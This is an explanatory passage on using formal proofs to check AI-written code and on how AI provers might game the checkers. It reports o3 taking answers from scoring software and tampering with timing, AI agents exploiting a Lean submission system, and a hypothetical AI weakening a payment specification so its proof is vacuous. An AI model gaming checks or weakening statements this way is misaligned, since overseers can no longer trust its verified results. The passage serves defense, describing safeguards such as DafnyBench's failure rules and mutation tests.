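An AI that can search through huge numbers of proofs may also find a way to fool the checker. Dalrymple argues that this is much harder than fooling ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A program can pass a fixed set of tests by memorising the answers. In 2025, METR reported that in one attempt OpenAI's model o3, asked to make a program faster, took the correct answer from the scoring software and interfered with the timing.

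A small proof checker leaves less code to attack, but it often runs inside a larger system that can also be attacked. AI agents exploited a Lean submission system by changing the notation in which it stated the problem. Researchers found flaws in the Linux proof checker's own rules and showed that it would accept a certificate for an unsafe program. Two separately written checkers would give some protection against such flaws, but not against an altered statement that both received.

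A prover can also make its task easier by weakening the statement. Suppose the firm asks an AI to specify and prove that its gateway never pays more than 2,000 euros. The AI might prove instead that the gateway never overpays a valid invoice, and define "valid" so that no invoice qualifies. The proof would be correct but worthless, because it would place no limit on what the gateway pays. Designers of tests for AI provers already guard against this. DafnyBench, a collection of programs for AI models to verify, counts an answer as a failure if the model has removed one of the original requirements or told the verifier to assume something false.

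The firm can settle the statement before the AI starts looking for a proof, and have someone else review the definitions. It can also check that the proof fails when it should. DeepMind ran AlphaProof Code on old versions of Signal with known flaws, and the system correctly found that they couldn't pass. The firm could remove the payment limit from a copy of its gateway and ask for the same proof. If the AI still produced one, either the statement would be too weak or the checker would be broken.
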